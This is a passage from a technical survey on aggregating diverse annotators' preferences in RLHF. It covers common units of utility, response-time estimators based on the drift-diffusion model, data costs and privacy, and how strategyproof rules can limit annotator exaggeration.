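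All the payments were hypothetical, since labelers earned about 15 dollars an hour but never had to spend any of it on a better response. Whitfill and Slocum cite a meta-analysis to argue that real and hypothetical payments usually do not differ much. If all labelers overstated what they would pay by the same factor, this would have the same effect as lowering $\beta$, and the ranking of responses would not change. If some overstated more than others, the average would lean toward the preferences of those who overstated more.

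CardinalPrefs cannot show how serious that problem is, because only five people labeled it, and each training example has a label from only one of them. Five people would also be far too few to estimate the average utility of a population.

### Whether one person's unit equals another's

Adding up utilities assumes that one unit means the same for everybody. This assumption is easier to see when people state how strong their preferences are, but methods based on choices depend on it too. Suppose annotator $i$ chooses A over B with probability $\sigma(\Delta_i/\tau_i)$, where $\Delta_i$ is the annotator's utility for A minus their utility for B, and $\tau_i$ is their own temperature. The choices then depend only on the ratio $\Delta_i/\tau_i$, so someone who cares twice as much has the same choice probabilities as someone who chooses with half the temperature.

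Suppose the minority in Population 2 prefers B by only 1, but these annotators are unusually decisive, with a temperature of about 0.257. Since $1/0.257$ is about 3.89, they still choose A 2 percent of the time. If their other preferences are smaller by the same factor, all their choices stay the same. Yet the average now favors A by $0.74-0.26=0.48$, instead of favoring B by 0.27. Linked answers, unanimous labels and utility functions fitted to each annotator cannot distinguish the two cases, even with unlimited data. These methods set everyone's temperature to 1, so they give a decisive annotator more weight than a less decisive one whose preferences are equally strong.

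In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) fitted a utility function to each participant's choices in four datasets. Participants wanted different things in Community Alignment and in a set of trolley problems, but in decisions about allocating kidneys and donated food, they differed mainly in the magnitude of their fitted preferences. A participant with larger fitted preferences may care more, or may just answer more consistently. The paper proves, in a model with linear utility, that ordinary RLHF also gives annotators more of what they want when their choices express the same preferences more strongly, whether or not those preferences are genuine.

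The question with a random threshold avoids this confusion. As long as errors average zero and stay within the range, their size does not affect the probability of a yes. If thresholds were in true units of utility, the decisive minority would count as preferring B by 1, and the average would correctly be +0.48. But thresholds in dollars or lottery odds are in true units only if a dollar, or the gap between G and H, is worth the same to everybody.

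D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, worked out which comparisons between people a sum of utilities requires. They describe a planner who ranks at least three options using everyone's utility functions. Three conditions apply throughout:

- The ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two.
- An option that is better for somebody and worse for nobody ranks higher.
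- It makes no difference which person has which utility function.

Suppose the ranking must also stay the same when the planner replaces each person's utility $u_i$ with $a_i+b\,u_i$, where the constant $a_i$ can differ between people but the positive factor $b$ is the same for all. Then the planner must rank options by the sum of utilities. The sum requires a common unit, to compare one person's gain with another's loss, but it does not require a common zero, so the planner never has to know who is better off. This fits preference data well, because choices and payments leave exactly the constants $a_i$ undetermined.

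If each person can have a separate factor $b_i$, however, the first two conditions leave only dictatorship, where one person's strict preferences always decide the ranking. Summing utilities fails because rescaling one person's utilities can change the ranking. If one annotator prefers A by 1 and another prefers B by 2, the sum is higher for B, but multiplying the first annotator's utilities by 3 makes it higher for A. A developer who knows nothing about how people's units compare therefore cannot justify any ranking by average utility, however well they know each person's utility function.

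D'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge the common criticism that the sum ignores how utility is distributed. Comparing levels as well as gains would make it possible to favor the worst-off, but Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, objects that even then every feasible rule must ignore a range of distributional issues.

### Ways to set a common unit

Researchers use several conventions to make different annotators' units comparable, and these conventions can lead to different conclusions about which response is better. The table shows A's average advantage over B under each convention in the running example.

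| Convention | What it treats as equal for everyone | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common temperature | How erratically people choose | +0.20 | −0.27 |
| Fixed range, with A and B the only responses | The gap between best and worst response | +0.20 | +0.48 |
| Division by standard deviation | The typical strength of preferences | +0.20 | +0.48 |
| Money, equal incomes | The value of a dollar | +0.20 | −0.27 |
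| Money, those who prefer B have a fifth of the others' income | The value of a dollar | +0.52 | +0.54 |

The third row assumes that each annotator's preferences are about as strong on other prompts as on this one. The last two rows show what people would pay if the utilities in the example are correct.

By convention, most methods based on choices use the same temperature for all annotators. This is reasonable if the annotators are equally attentive and able to judge the responses. If some are tired or lack expertise, their choices are more erratic, so their preferences look weaker than they are.

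With a fixed range, each person's worst response gets a utility of 0 and the best gets 1. The lottery over G and H produces such a scale automatically, and Caragiannis and Procaccia use a similar one in which each agent's utilities add up to 1. A fixed range keeps people with unusually large numbers from dominating the average, but it also removes real differences in what is at stake. With only two responses, everyone's preference has a strength of 1, so averaging gives the same result as a majority vote. With the three summaries of different lengths, the medium one would get an average of 0.50 and the other two 0.33 each, so rescaling would wrongly rank the medium one first, as Borda count did, although it has the lowest average utility before rescaling.

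Gölz and colleagues make the weaker assumption that a person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, without having to reach either end. Someone who hardly cares can have utilities of 0.50 and 0.51, and so have little influence on the average. The bound limits each person's influence but does not make everyone's influence equal.

Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's payments by that labeler's standard deviation. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying a utility function by a constant leaves the underlying preference unchanged. But the theorem covers only one preference and one constant. Dividing different people's payments by different constants changes the average, as the example of a preference for A by 1 and a preference for B by 2 showed. The division is still sensible in their own setting, because the five labelers are there to measure one developer's preferences, and differences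 in their scales need to be corrected. It is harder to defend when the annotators' own interests should count.

Dividing by the standard deviation preserves differences between prompts. Suppose someone has preferences of strength 1 on 99 prompts and strength 10 on the hundredth, and the preferences point in each direction about equally often. The standard deviation is about 1.4, so the strong preference still counts as about 7 after the division. A low-income student who cares mainly about the Pell Grant would still have a strong influence on that subject. But someone with high stakes on every prompt would lose all the extra weight.

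Money is a unit that people already know how to use, but its value to them depends on how much they have. *A Statistical Method for Measuring 'Marginal Utility'* describes a curve showing the desire for one more dollar falling as income rises. If utility grows with the logarithm of income, for instance, a dollar is worth five times as much to someone with a fifth of the income, so that person will pay only a fifth as much for the same improvement.

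The Pell Grant example shows how this could go wrong. If the minority in Population 2 were low-income applicants with a fifth of the other applicants' income, their preference of 3.886 for the response that mentions the grant would appear as a payment of only 0.78, and A would win by 0.54. Even in Population 1, where everyone's preference is equally strong, B would win by 0.28 if the people who prefer A had a fifth of the others' income.

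A developer could correct for this by dividing each payment by the annotator's income, which is right for small payments if utility is logarithmic in income. The developer would then have to ask annotators what they earn and rely on that assumption about utility. Paying in lottery odds removes the need to know incomes, but brings back the assumption that the gap between G and H matters equally to everyone.

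## Recording how long annotators take to choose

Payments and lotteries require annotators to put a number on how much they prefer a response. A developer can also infer the strength of a preference from how long an annotator takes to choose, because people tend to take longer when they value the responses about equally. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that choices and response times together identify average utility, even if the annotators are anonymous and each answers only once. The proof relies on a psychological model of how people decide.

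### The drift-diffusion model

In the drift-diffusion model, a person who compares A with B gathers noisy evidence until it favors one of them clearly enough. The evidence starts at zero. Impressions in favor of A push it up, and impressions in favor of B push it down. After time $\tau$ it stands at

$$v\,\tau + W(\tau).$$

The drift $v$ is the annotator's utility for A minus their utility for B. $W$ is Brownian motion, random noise whose variance grows by 1 per unit of time. The annotator chooses A if the evidence reaches an upper boundary $b$ first and B if it reaches $-b$ first. The response time $T$ is when the evidence first reaches either boundary. A cautious annotator has a high boundary.

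Two formulas follow from this:

$$P(A)=\sigma(2bv),\qquad \mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{b\,\tanh(bv)}{v}.$$

The mean time is $b^2$ if $v=0$. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a temperature of $1/(2b)$, so a developer who ignores the times gets the usual model of choice. A boundary of 0.5 gives the temperature of 1 that the running example uses.

| Strength of preference | Picks the preferred response | Mean response time |
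|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.231 |
| 3.886 | 98.0% | 0.123 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 0.050 |

These times are in units set by the noise, not in seconds. Strengthening a preference from 3.886 to 10 cuts the mean response time by more than half, so response times still give information about preference strength where the choice curve is flat.

In Population 1 everyone has a preference of strength 1, so the mean time is 0.231. In Population 2 it is $0.74\times0.231+0.26\times0.123=0.203$. A few hundred answers are enough to detect this difference, even though A wins 54.6 percent of the choices in both populations. The mean time shows that some people in Population 2 have strong preferences, but not which response they prefer. To find that out, the developer has to combine each time with the corresponding choice.

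### Turning each answer into an estimate

Let $Z$ be $+1$ if the annotator chooses A and $-1$ if the annotator chooses B. The average of $Z$ over one annotator's repeated choices is $\tanh(bv)$, so dividing it by the mean time gives the utility difference:

$$v=b\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[Z]}{\mathbb{E}[T]}.$$

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) builds a training method on this identity, assuming that all annotators share one utility function.

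The identity does not generally hold for a mixture of annotators. It gives the correct value of 0.20 in Population 1, but only because all preferences there are equally strong. In Population 2 it gives $0.5\times0.0924/0.2031=+0.23$, while the true average is −0.27. The ratio averages the annotators' utility differences, weighting each by the annotator's mean response time, so people with strong preferences count for less because they decide quickly. The minority makes up 26 percent of Population 2 but gets only 16 percent of the weight.

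Echenique and colleagues avoid this by converting every answer into an estimate of that annotator's utility difference before averaging. They multiply $Z$ by a weight that depends on the response time:

$$w_b(t)=\frac{\sum_{k\ge0}\big(\frac{c_k^2}{t}-1\big)e^{-c_k^2/2t}}{\sum_{k\ge0}(-1)^k c_k\,e^{-c_k^2/2t}},\qquad c_k=(2k+1)\,b.$$

For fast answers this is close to $b/t-1/b$. With $b=0.5$, choosing A after 0.05 units of time counts as a preference for A of 8.0. This value falls to 3.0 after 0.1 units, 0.65 after 0.2 and 0.03 after 0.4. Choosing B gives the same values with a minus sign.

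Theorem 1 of the paper shows that $Z\,w_b(T)$ equals $v$ on average, for every $v$. The proof starts from a surprising property of the model. For one annotator and one pair of responses, the choice and the time are independent, so mistakes take just as long as correct choices. The average of the product is therefore $\tanh(bv)$ times the average weight, and the average weight has to be $v/\tanh(bv)$. Now let $f_0$ be the density of response times for an indifferent annotator. A drift of $v$ multiplies this density by $\cosh(bv)\,e^{-v^2t/2}$. Writing $s$ for $v^2/2$ turns the requirement into

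$$\int_0^\infty w_b(t)\,f_0(t)\,e^{-st}\,dt=\frac{\sqrt{2s}}{\sinh(b\sqrt{2s})}.$$

The left-hand side is the Laplace transform of $w_b f_0$. A Laplace transform determines its function, so inverting the right-hand side and dividing by $f_0$ gives $w_b$, the only smooth function of time that satisfies the equation.

Because each answer is correct on average for the person who gave it, the mean over many people is correct for the population, regardless of how many annotator types there are or who belongs to which. Single answers are very noisy, with a standard deviation of about 4.3 in Population 2. If the boundary is known, about 1,000 answers are enough to place that population's average two standard errors below zero. The same result took 1,400 answers to questions with a random threshold, or 250 exact statements of utility differences.

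The tiny minorities with enormous preferences that appear in the impossibility proofs can be detected from response times, but not from choices alone. Someone who prefers A by 1,000 decides almost at once, in about 0.0005 units of time, and their answer counts as roughly 1,000. If one annotator in 1,000 is like this, the minority raises the expected estimate by 1, which is the correct amount. The sample still has to include such a person, and a sample of 1,000 annotators includes none 37 percent of the time. Echenique and colleagues conclude that response times reduce the distortion to 1, its best possible value, but this holds for each population as data grow without limit, not for any fixed number of answers.

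### Estimating the boundary

The weight depends on the boundary, which developers don't know. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) presents a general method for estimating preferences from choices and response times. The 2026 paper adds a way to estimate a shared boundary from the fastest responses.

Evidence that reaches a boundary extremely early does so because of noise, since the drift has had almost no time to affect it. How often such early decisions occur therefore depends mainly on the distance $b$ to the boundary. To estimate $b$, the developer computes $L(\lambda)$, the average of $e^{-\lambda T}$ over all answers, for a large $\lambda$, so that only the fastest answers contribute much. As $\lambda$ grows, $L(\lambda)$ falls roughly like $e^{-b\sqrt{2\lambda}}$ whatever mixture of preferences the population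 has, so $-\log L(\lambda)/\sqrt{2\lambda}$ approaches $b$.

That estimate converges slowly. Comparing two values of $\lambda$ cancels the largest part of its error:

$$\hat b=\frac{\log L(\lambda)-\log L(4\lambda)}{\sqrt{2\lambda}}.$$

With 10,000 answers, the paper's rule sets $\lambda$ to about 28. Without sampling error, the simple estimate for Population 2 would then be 0.36, and the corrected estimate would be 0.49. The true value is 0.5.

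Theorem 4 combines the two steps. It applies when every annotator follows the drift-diffusion model with the same boundary and their utility differences are limited in size. If the developer estimates $b$ from the response times and uses the estimate in the weight, the mean of $Z\,w_{\hat b}(T)$ converges to the true average utility difference as answers accumulate. The developer needs only one answer per annotator and doesn't need to know annotators' identities or types. An appendix extends the result to unbounded utility differences with thin enough tails, such as normally distributed ones.

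To extend this from a single pair of responses to many different pairs, Echenique and colleagues use the same linear utility model as Chidambaram and colleagues. They regress the values $Z\,w_{\hat b}(T)$ on the feature differences by ordinary least squares, and the coefficients converge to the population's average weights (Theorem 5). This method does not need comparisons between nearly identical responses, unlike the one that uses pooled choices alone.

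The paper leaves training a policy to future work. A natural approach would be to use CDPO, Whitfill and Slocum's method, with the values $Z\,w_{\hat b}(T)$ in place of stated payments. CDPO would then approach the target policy under the same assumptions.

### Experiments with simulated and real choices

In the first simulations, annotators choose between two options with a boundary of 1.25 and an average utility difference of 0.25. Echenique and colleagues compared their method with a Bradley–Terry estimate based on choices alone, and gave that estimate the true boundary. As the data grew from 1,000 to a million answers, the new method's error kept falling, but the choice-only estimate's error stopped falling. Annotators in these populations disagreed mildly. In one population, utility differences are spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.75, and the choice-only estimate converges to about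 0.22, which is 11 percent too low but has the right sign.

A second set of simulations used options with four features and up to 10 million answers. The average weights were the same throughout, but individual weights followed a normal, uniform, beta or Laplace distribution. The error of the choice-only method leveled off in all four cases. The new method did nearly as well as a version that was given the true boundary.

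For a test on real people, the researchers used data that Amasino and colleagues published in 2019. Participants chose between a smaller sum of money today, from $0.50 to $9.50, and $10 after a delay of between a day and a year. After exclusions, the data included 98 participants and 13,793 choices, about 140 per person. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant and used the average of the fitted weights as the target. They then sampled up to 5,000 answers without identifiers and tried to recover that average.

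Because the boundary was unknown, they compared only the direction of the estimated weights with the target, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match. The similarity leveled off at 0.993 to 0.994 with choices alone and reached about 0.998 with response times. These values correspond to angular errors of about 6.5 and 3.6 degrees.

This is an improvement, but on an easy problem. The model has only two features, the differences in money and in delay, so the direction is a single number for how people trade one against the other. The target also comes from a Bradley–Terry fit that gives everyone the same temperature, so it would be wrong if participants differed in caution. Finally, the participants were not judging model responses. Two sums of money and a delay take a moment to read, whereas comparing two long texts can take minutes.

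### What else affects response times

In the 2025 study *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, annotators took 419 seconds on average to choose between two long responses to a deliberately difficult query, even after the researchers dropped outliers to reduce the effect of breaks and distractions. The annotators must have spent much of that time reading, which the basic drift-diffusion model does not account for.

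Psychologists call time spent on anything other than weighing the options "non-decision time". Even a constant delay distorts the boundary estimate, because it removes the very fast answers the estimate depends on. If everyone in Population 2 took 0.1 units of time to read before starting to decide, the estimated boundary from 10,000 answers would be about 1.6 instead of 0.5. Echenique and colleagues correct for this by comparing three values of $\lambda$ instead of two, which lets them estimate both the delay and the boundary. They subtract the estimated delay from every response time and discard answers with almost no time left. They prove that the result still converges to average utility if the delay is the same for every answer.

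Some responses take longer to read than others. For long responses, the researchers suggest adding a feature to the utility function that captures how hard a pair is to compare. That seems unlikely to work in general, because a feature changes the drift, which pushes the evidence toward one of the two responses, whereas reading delays the decision without favoring either. Measuring the delay directly may be more promising, for instance by showing the choice buttons only after the annotator has finished reading, but people often start to form a preference while they read.

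The assumption of a shared boundary is also doubtful. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators read pairs of roughly 500-word stories and rated them on six dimensions. The median time per pair ranged from 108 seconds for the fastest annotator to 418 for the slowest. Reading both stories in 108 seconds would take more than 500 words a minute, so the fastest annotator may have skimmed. If the whole difference came from caution, the slowest annotator's boundary would be about twice the fastest one's, because an indifferent person's decision time grows with the square of the boundary.

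Echenique and colleagues prove that if annotators' boundaries differ, the simple version of their boundary estimate converges to the lowest boundary in the population. Suppose a few hasty annotators in Population 2 have a boundary of 0.25 and the rest, who are more cautious, have 0.5. With enough data, the developer would use 0.25 for everybody. A cautious annotator's preference of 1 would then count as 0.11, and a preference of 3.886 as 0.54. The hasty annotators would keep their full weight, so each would count seven to nine times as much as a cautious one with an equally strong preference.

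In principle, response times can distinguish caution from strong preferences, which choices alone cannot do. In the drift-diffusion model, the decisive minority from the previous section prefers B by only 1 but has a boundary of 1.943. Its members take 15 times as long to decide as people who really prefer B by 3.886. But a method that assumes a shared boundary of 0.5 would treat this slowness as indifference and estimate A's average advantage at 0.74 instead of the true 0.48.

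To address this, the researchers group annotators by something observable, such as the task, the annotation interface or the demographic pool, and estimate a boundary for each group. This works if people within a group are similarly cautious. Collecting several answers from each annotator would allow a separate boundary for each person, but would give up the method's main advantage. Even then, the drift is measured relative to the noise in each person's evidence, so annotators' drifts share a common unit, and can be compared, only if their evidence is equally noisy.

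If an annotator leaves for coffee before choosing, the recorded time is very long and the answer counts as almost zero. When everyone is equally likely to be distracted, this shrinks all the estimates by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. Distraction matters more if it is common among annotators who share a particular preference, because that preference then has less influence on the average.

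Careless fast clicks are worse. Suppose 1 percent of the answers in Population 2 are random clicks after 0.01 units of time, or 20 seconds if the average answer takes 400 seconds. The boundary estimated from 10,000 answers would drop from 0.49 to 0.36. Even with the correct boundary, each random click would count as a preference of 48 for one response or the other. These errors cancel on average, but they more than double the number of answers needed for a given precision. Removing all suspiciously fast answers isn't safe, because people with the strongest preferences also answer fast.

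### Response times in reward modeling

Two other research groups have used response times to train reward models, but their aim is to learn one utility function from fewer answers rather than to average many utility functions.

Sawarni and colleagues show that response times help most when preferences are strong. Their formulas imply that, for a known boundary and a single repeated comparison, estimating a preference of strength 1 takes 1.2 times as many answers from choices alone as from choices and times together. The ratio rises to 6 for a strength of 3.886 and 15 for a strength of 5. As preferences get stronger, the squared error grows exponentially with choices alone but only polynomially when times are included.

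To get this benefit with a neural network, they first make rough estimates $\tilde r$ of the utility difference and $\tilde t$ of the mean response time for each pair. With the boundary set to 1, they then fit the final utility difference $r$ by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Z-(T-\tilde t\,)\,\tilde r-r\,\tilde t\,\big)^2\Big].$$

The middle term makes the loss insensitive to small errors in the rough estimates, including errors from a slightly wrong guess about reading time. In a test with image pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of preferences between generated images, this loss gave clearly lower errors than training on choices alone. The test used choices and times simulated from the scores of an existing reward model.

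The method does not solve the problem of disagreement. If the rough estimate of the mean time is accurate, the loss is lowest where $r$ equals the mean of $Z$ divided by the mean of $T$, the same ratio that wrongly favors A in Population 2.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes a much weaker assumption about time, namely only that, among similar comparisons by the same annotator, a faster answer indicates a stronger preference. The method sorts each annotator's comparisons by response time and trains the reward model to give larger utility differences to the faster ones. It never compares one annotator's times with another's, so differences in speed between annotators do no harm, but the developer has to know which answers came from the same person.

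In simulations with small datasets, ResponseRank needed 61 to 83 percent of the data to match ordinary Bradley–Terry training, which ignores response times. The simulated annotators worked at very different speeds. When the choices and times came from a drift-diffusion model, ResponseRank correctly predicted 77.7 percent of new choices, compared with 76.3 percent for ordinary training. Ranking all annotators' times together lowered ResponseRank's figure to 69.9 percent, below that of ordinary training.

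Response times did not help on real judgments of text. Kaufmann and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared model responses. They tried several ways to rank the comparisons by strength and tested the resulting reward models on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

| Ranking of comparisons | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (choices only) | 52.6 |
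| By response time | 47.2 |
| At random | 47.7 |
| By the annotator's stated strength | 53.2 |
| By agreement among four annotators | 55.6 |

Ranking by response time did no better than ranking at random. The two versions also performed almost equally well on new pairs from MultiPref itself, predicting 72.4 and 72.2 percent of the majority choices.

The recorded times suggest a reason for the low benchmark score. An annotator's response times had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement among annotators, which the researchers used as a stand-in for strength of preference. Controlling for length weakened the correlation with agreement to −0.05. Agreement is an imperfect stand-in, because people who strongly prefer opposite responses would all answer quickly and still disagree. However, the low benchmark score does not depend on using agreement to measure strength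 of preference.

MultiPref's times also include more than the decision, since they cover rating helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, stating how strong the preference was and justifying it. Kaufmann and colleagues think that times might be more informative in a dataset where people only pick one of two responses. The estimator of Echenique and colleagues would need such data too, since it uses the exact response times and not just their order.

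## What the extra data cost

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on 100,000 comparisons. The table shows what each design would need. Figures marked "est." are estimates based on assumptions from earlier sections.

| Data | Labels | Extra time per label | Answers per person | What to train | Data held about each annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled choices | 100,000 | none | 1 | one policy | none |
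| Linked pairs of answers | 100,000 | none | 2 | one policy, one joint-likelihood model | a random identifier |
| Three-way choices | 100,000 | up to 50% (est.) | 1 | one policy per type | none |
| Unanimous labels from three types | at least 600,000 (est.) | none | 1 | one policy | the annotator's type |
| Individual utility functions with ten shared features | 100,000 | none | 160 (est.) | one reward model, ten weights per person, one policy | every choice the person made |
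| Stated payments | 100,000 | 6–10% | 1 | one policy | payments, perhaps income |
| Response times | 100,000 | none | 1 | one policy | the duration of each choice |

The figure for stated payments is the only one based on actual labeling times, and it is rough because the five labelers in Whitfill and Slocum's study reported their times informally. The estimate for three-way choices assumes that annotators spend all their time reading, so a third response adds 50% to the time. The estimate for unanimous labels comes from the experiment on text length, where each unanimous comparison took at least six labels.

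The labelers who stated payments earned about $15 an hour. If we assume a comparison takes two minutes, a label costs 50 cents and the pooled dataset costs $50,000. Asking labelers to state payments would add $3,000 to $5,000, including a third response would add up to $25,000, and getting unanimous labels would add at least $250,000. Annotators needed 419 seconds per comparison for long answers to difficult queries. At that rate, the pooled dataset alone would cost about $175,000.

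A label is also more informative in some designs than in others. The next table shows how many answers each design needs to put the average preference in Population 2 of the running example two standard errors below zero, which would show that B is better.

| Data | Answers | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Exact statements of utility differences | 250 | People know and report how strong their preferences are |
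| Choices by members of two known types, analyzed separately | 680 | The developer knows the types and their sizes |
| Choices with response times | 1,000 | Everyone has the same, known decision boundary |
| Yes-or-no answers to a random threshold | 1,400 | Nobody's preference is stronger than 5 |
| Unanimous labels, three from the majority and one from the minority | 3,700 | Bradley–Terry errors, known types |
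| Choices between responses a quarter as different | 6,300 | Utility is linear in known features |
| Three linked answers per person | 13,000 | There are exactly two types, and answers are independent |

Anonymous choices between A and B would never be enough to identify the target policy. A real model generalizes from one pair of responses to another, so a developer does not need thousands of answers about every pair, but the ratios still indicate how informative the answers are. Collecting stated payments adds 6 to 10 percent to labeling time, which is worthwhile if they are even close to as informative as exact statements. Linking each annotator's answers takes almost no extra effort but yields little information per answer.

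### How many answers people give

Finding and instructing an annotator costs the same however many answers they give, so no developer would recruit 100,000 people to answer once each, even though several designs need only one answer per person. Community Alignment, the five-country dataset, has over 200,000 judgments from over 3,000 annotators, or about 65 each. The five labelers who stated payments gave about 5,000 answers each. Large datasets therefore already contain many answers from the same people, and to link them the developer only has to record who gave each answer.

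Individual utility functions are the exception, because 65 answers may not be enough to fit one. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a function to each participant in four datasets and tested it on choices left out of the fitting. For kidney allocation, with 480 answers per person and five features, the functions predicted 88 percent of new choices. For Community Alignment, with 57 answers and 15 features, they predicted 75 percent, and for trolley problems, with 69 answers and 20 features, 60 percent. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so the number of answers explains only part of the difference in accuracy.

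Using all of a language model's own features is impractical even for small models. Liu, Shi and Sun list 768 features for the smallest version of GPT-2. At 16 answers per feature, each person would have to give about 12,000 answers.

Storage depends on what the developer keeps for each person. With ten shared features, 100,000 labels cover 625 people, and storing ten weights for each person takes 6,250 numbers. Storing a separate 8-billion-parameter policy for each person, at two bytes per parameter, would take 10 terabytes. Park and colleagues also think fine-tuning a model for each person may be impractical, and they propose one model per cluster of people instead.

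### Identifiers, profiles and timing logs

A random identifier links answers without naming the person. Corrected DPO only needs answers linked in pairs, so an annotator who gives 60 answers could appear in the data as 30 unconnected pairs, each with its own identifier, and the joint-likelihood model could still learn from them. Individual utility functions need one identifier for all 60 answers, which together may reveal a good deal about the person's politics or religion.

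Such a record can still identify an annotator after names are removed. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data remain personal as long as someone can reasonably trace them back to a person, for instance through the table that matches identifiers to payment accounts. A developer can delete that table once everyone has been paid. Profiles are harder to anonymize, because a combination of age, ethnicity, education and country may fit only one annotator, as it did for some people in the study by Orlikowski and colleagues.

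The GDPR also gives special protection to data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, and to data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. It gives the same protection to genetic data, and to biometric data that identify a person. Using any of these requires explicit consent or another specific legal ground. PRISM records ethnicity and religion, and dividing annotators into Republicans and Democrats records political opinions. Age, gender, education and income are ordinary personal data. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the protection extends to data that reveal a sensitive characteristic only indirectly, so a utility function fitted to someone's choices about abortion could qualify even if nobody asked them about their politics.

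A full timing log shows when annotators work, how long their breaks are and how much they slow down over a day, even though it contains no opinions. An employer could use it to dismiss slow workers. Workers who know this have a reason to click quickly, and if they do, their response times no longer measure how strong their preferences are. The estimator of Echenique and colleagues needs only the duration of each choice, so a developer using it can discard the clock times. The developer can also discard the identifiers unless boundaries differ between people, whereas ResponseRank requires them.

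### Why exaggeration pays

If annotators care what the trained model does, they can gain by answering dishonestly. Suppose Ann prefers A by 1 and Ben prefers B by 2. They supply the same number of labels, $\beta$ is 1, and the starting model gives both responses equal probability. When both are honest, Ann picks A 73.1 percent of the time and Ben picks it 11.9 percent of the time, so the trained model produces A 42.5 percent of the time. If Ann always picks A, as though her preference were enormous, the model produces A 56 percent of the time. Her expected utility rises by 0.13 and Ben's falls by 0.27. Ben can retaliate by always picking B, which lowers A's share to 50 percent. If each person's less preferred response has zero utility, their average utility is then 0.75, compared with 0.79 when both were honest.

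Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this holds generally when utility is linear in known features and each annotator supplies the same share of the labels on every question. Under ordinary training, an annotator always gains by acting as though all their preferences were stronger, and exaggerating more always helps more, so there is no best degree of exaggeration. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already shown that Borda count gives annotators reasons to misreport. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* concludes that collecting feedback is a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with finding rules under which self-interested people do best by telling the truth.

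Pooling choices at least limits how much Ann can distort the result, since she can only pick A every time. Designs that measure strength of preference remove that limit. If Ann states a preference of 10 for A and Ben honestly states 2 for B, the average favors A by 4 and the model gives A a probability of 98 percent, whereas the target policy gives it 38 percent. Making annotators pay real money for the response on the screen would not fully solve this, because Ann might overpay once to influence a model she will use for years.

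Annotators can abuse response times in the same way. With a boundary of 0.5, a click on A after 0.01 units of time counts as a preference of 48. If ten people in a sample of 1,000 from Population 2 agreed to click A that quickly, they would move the estimated average from −0.27 to about +0.2 and reverse the result.

It is unknown how often annotators do any of this. The theorems show what people could gain, but a contractor who never uses the model has little reason to bother. The risk is greater when users supply the feedback. Park and colleagues point to online rating systems, where people give extreme scores to pull the overall rating toward their own view.

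### Rules that reward honesty

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that letting annotators vote on each question separately is strategyproof, as long as a vote for a response never makes that response less likely. An annotator's expected utility is a sum over questions, and a vote on each question can only help the chosen response, so voting for the response one prefers is always best. Votes don't record how strongly annotators prefer a response, so annotators can't exaggerate their preferences.

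Random dictatorship is a special case. For each question, the system picks an annotator at random and gives the response that person prefers. A single model can reproduce the result on average, at least to a close approximation, so the developer does not have to store one per person. As annotators become more decisive, ordinary training approaches the same outcome, and it became a random dictatorship when Ann and Ben both exaggerated as much as they could.

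These rules lose the information about strength of preference that the designs in earlier sections were meant to collect. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured the resulting loss as a share of the best possible gain in average utility over choosing at random. Random dictatorship lost 16 percent of that gain for kidney allocation, 26 percent for Community Alignment, 31 percent for donated food and 42 percent for trolley problems. The loss was smallest where people agreed most about which option was better. In theory it has no upper limit. It exceeds the whole gain in Population 2, where random dictatorship chooses A 74 percent of the time and does worse on average than tossing a coin.

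Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove a harsher worst case. For any strategyproof method, there is a population of $k$ annotators in which it achieves at most $1/k$ of the best average utility. For example, suppose each of 100 annotators has a favorite response that is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, while a compromise is worth 0.99 to everybody. Random dictatorship always picks one annotator's favorite over the compromise, so its average utility is 0.01.

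They also show that a method that adds up fitted utilities is easy to manipulate. Say that responses vary in detail and warmth, and that one annotator cares only about detail and another only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. Response A scores 0.5 on both qualities, and response B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. Total utility is 1 for A and 0.75 for B, so the method picks A. If the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, the apparent total for A falls to 0.5 and the method picks B, which the first annotator prefers. In the worst case, a single annotator who lies this way about a quality nobody cares about can destroy almost all of the achievable average utility.

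The proposed remedy is to replace the average with a median. The learner fits each annotator's weights, takes the median weight for each feature, and picks the policy that does best under the least favorable weights consistent with the data. An annotator whose weight is already above the median cannot raise the median by exaggerating. Because the fitted weights contain errors, a small incentive to lie remains, but its upper bound halves when each annotator gives four times as many answers. The guarantee requires that a policy can adjust every feature independently, which is doubtful for text, where more detailed answers are usually longer.

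The median learner loses average utility whenever preferences are skewed. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that it approaches the best policy as the numbers of annotators and answers increase, but the proof relies on the median weight approaching the mean. In Population 2, the median preference favors A by 1 and the mean favors B by 0.27, and recruiting more people changes neither. Another term in their error bound grows with the number of annotators, so keeping that term constant when the number doubles requires four times as many answers from each person.

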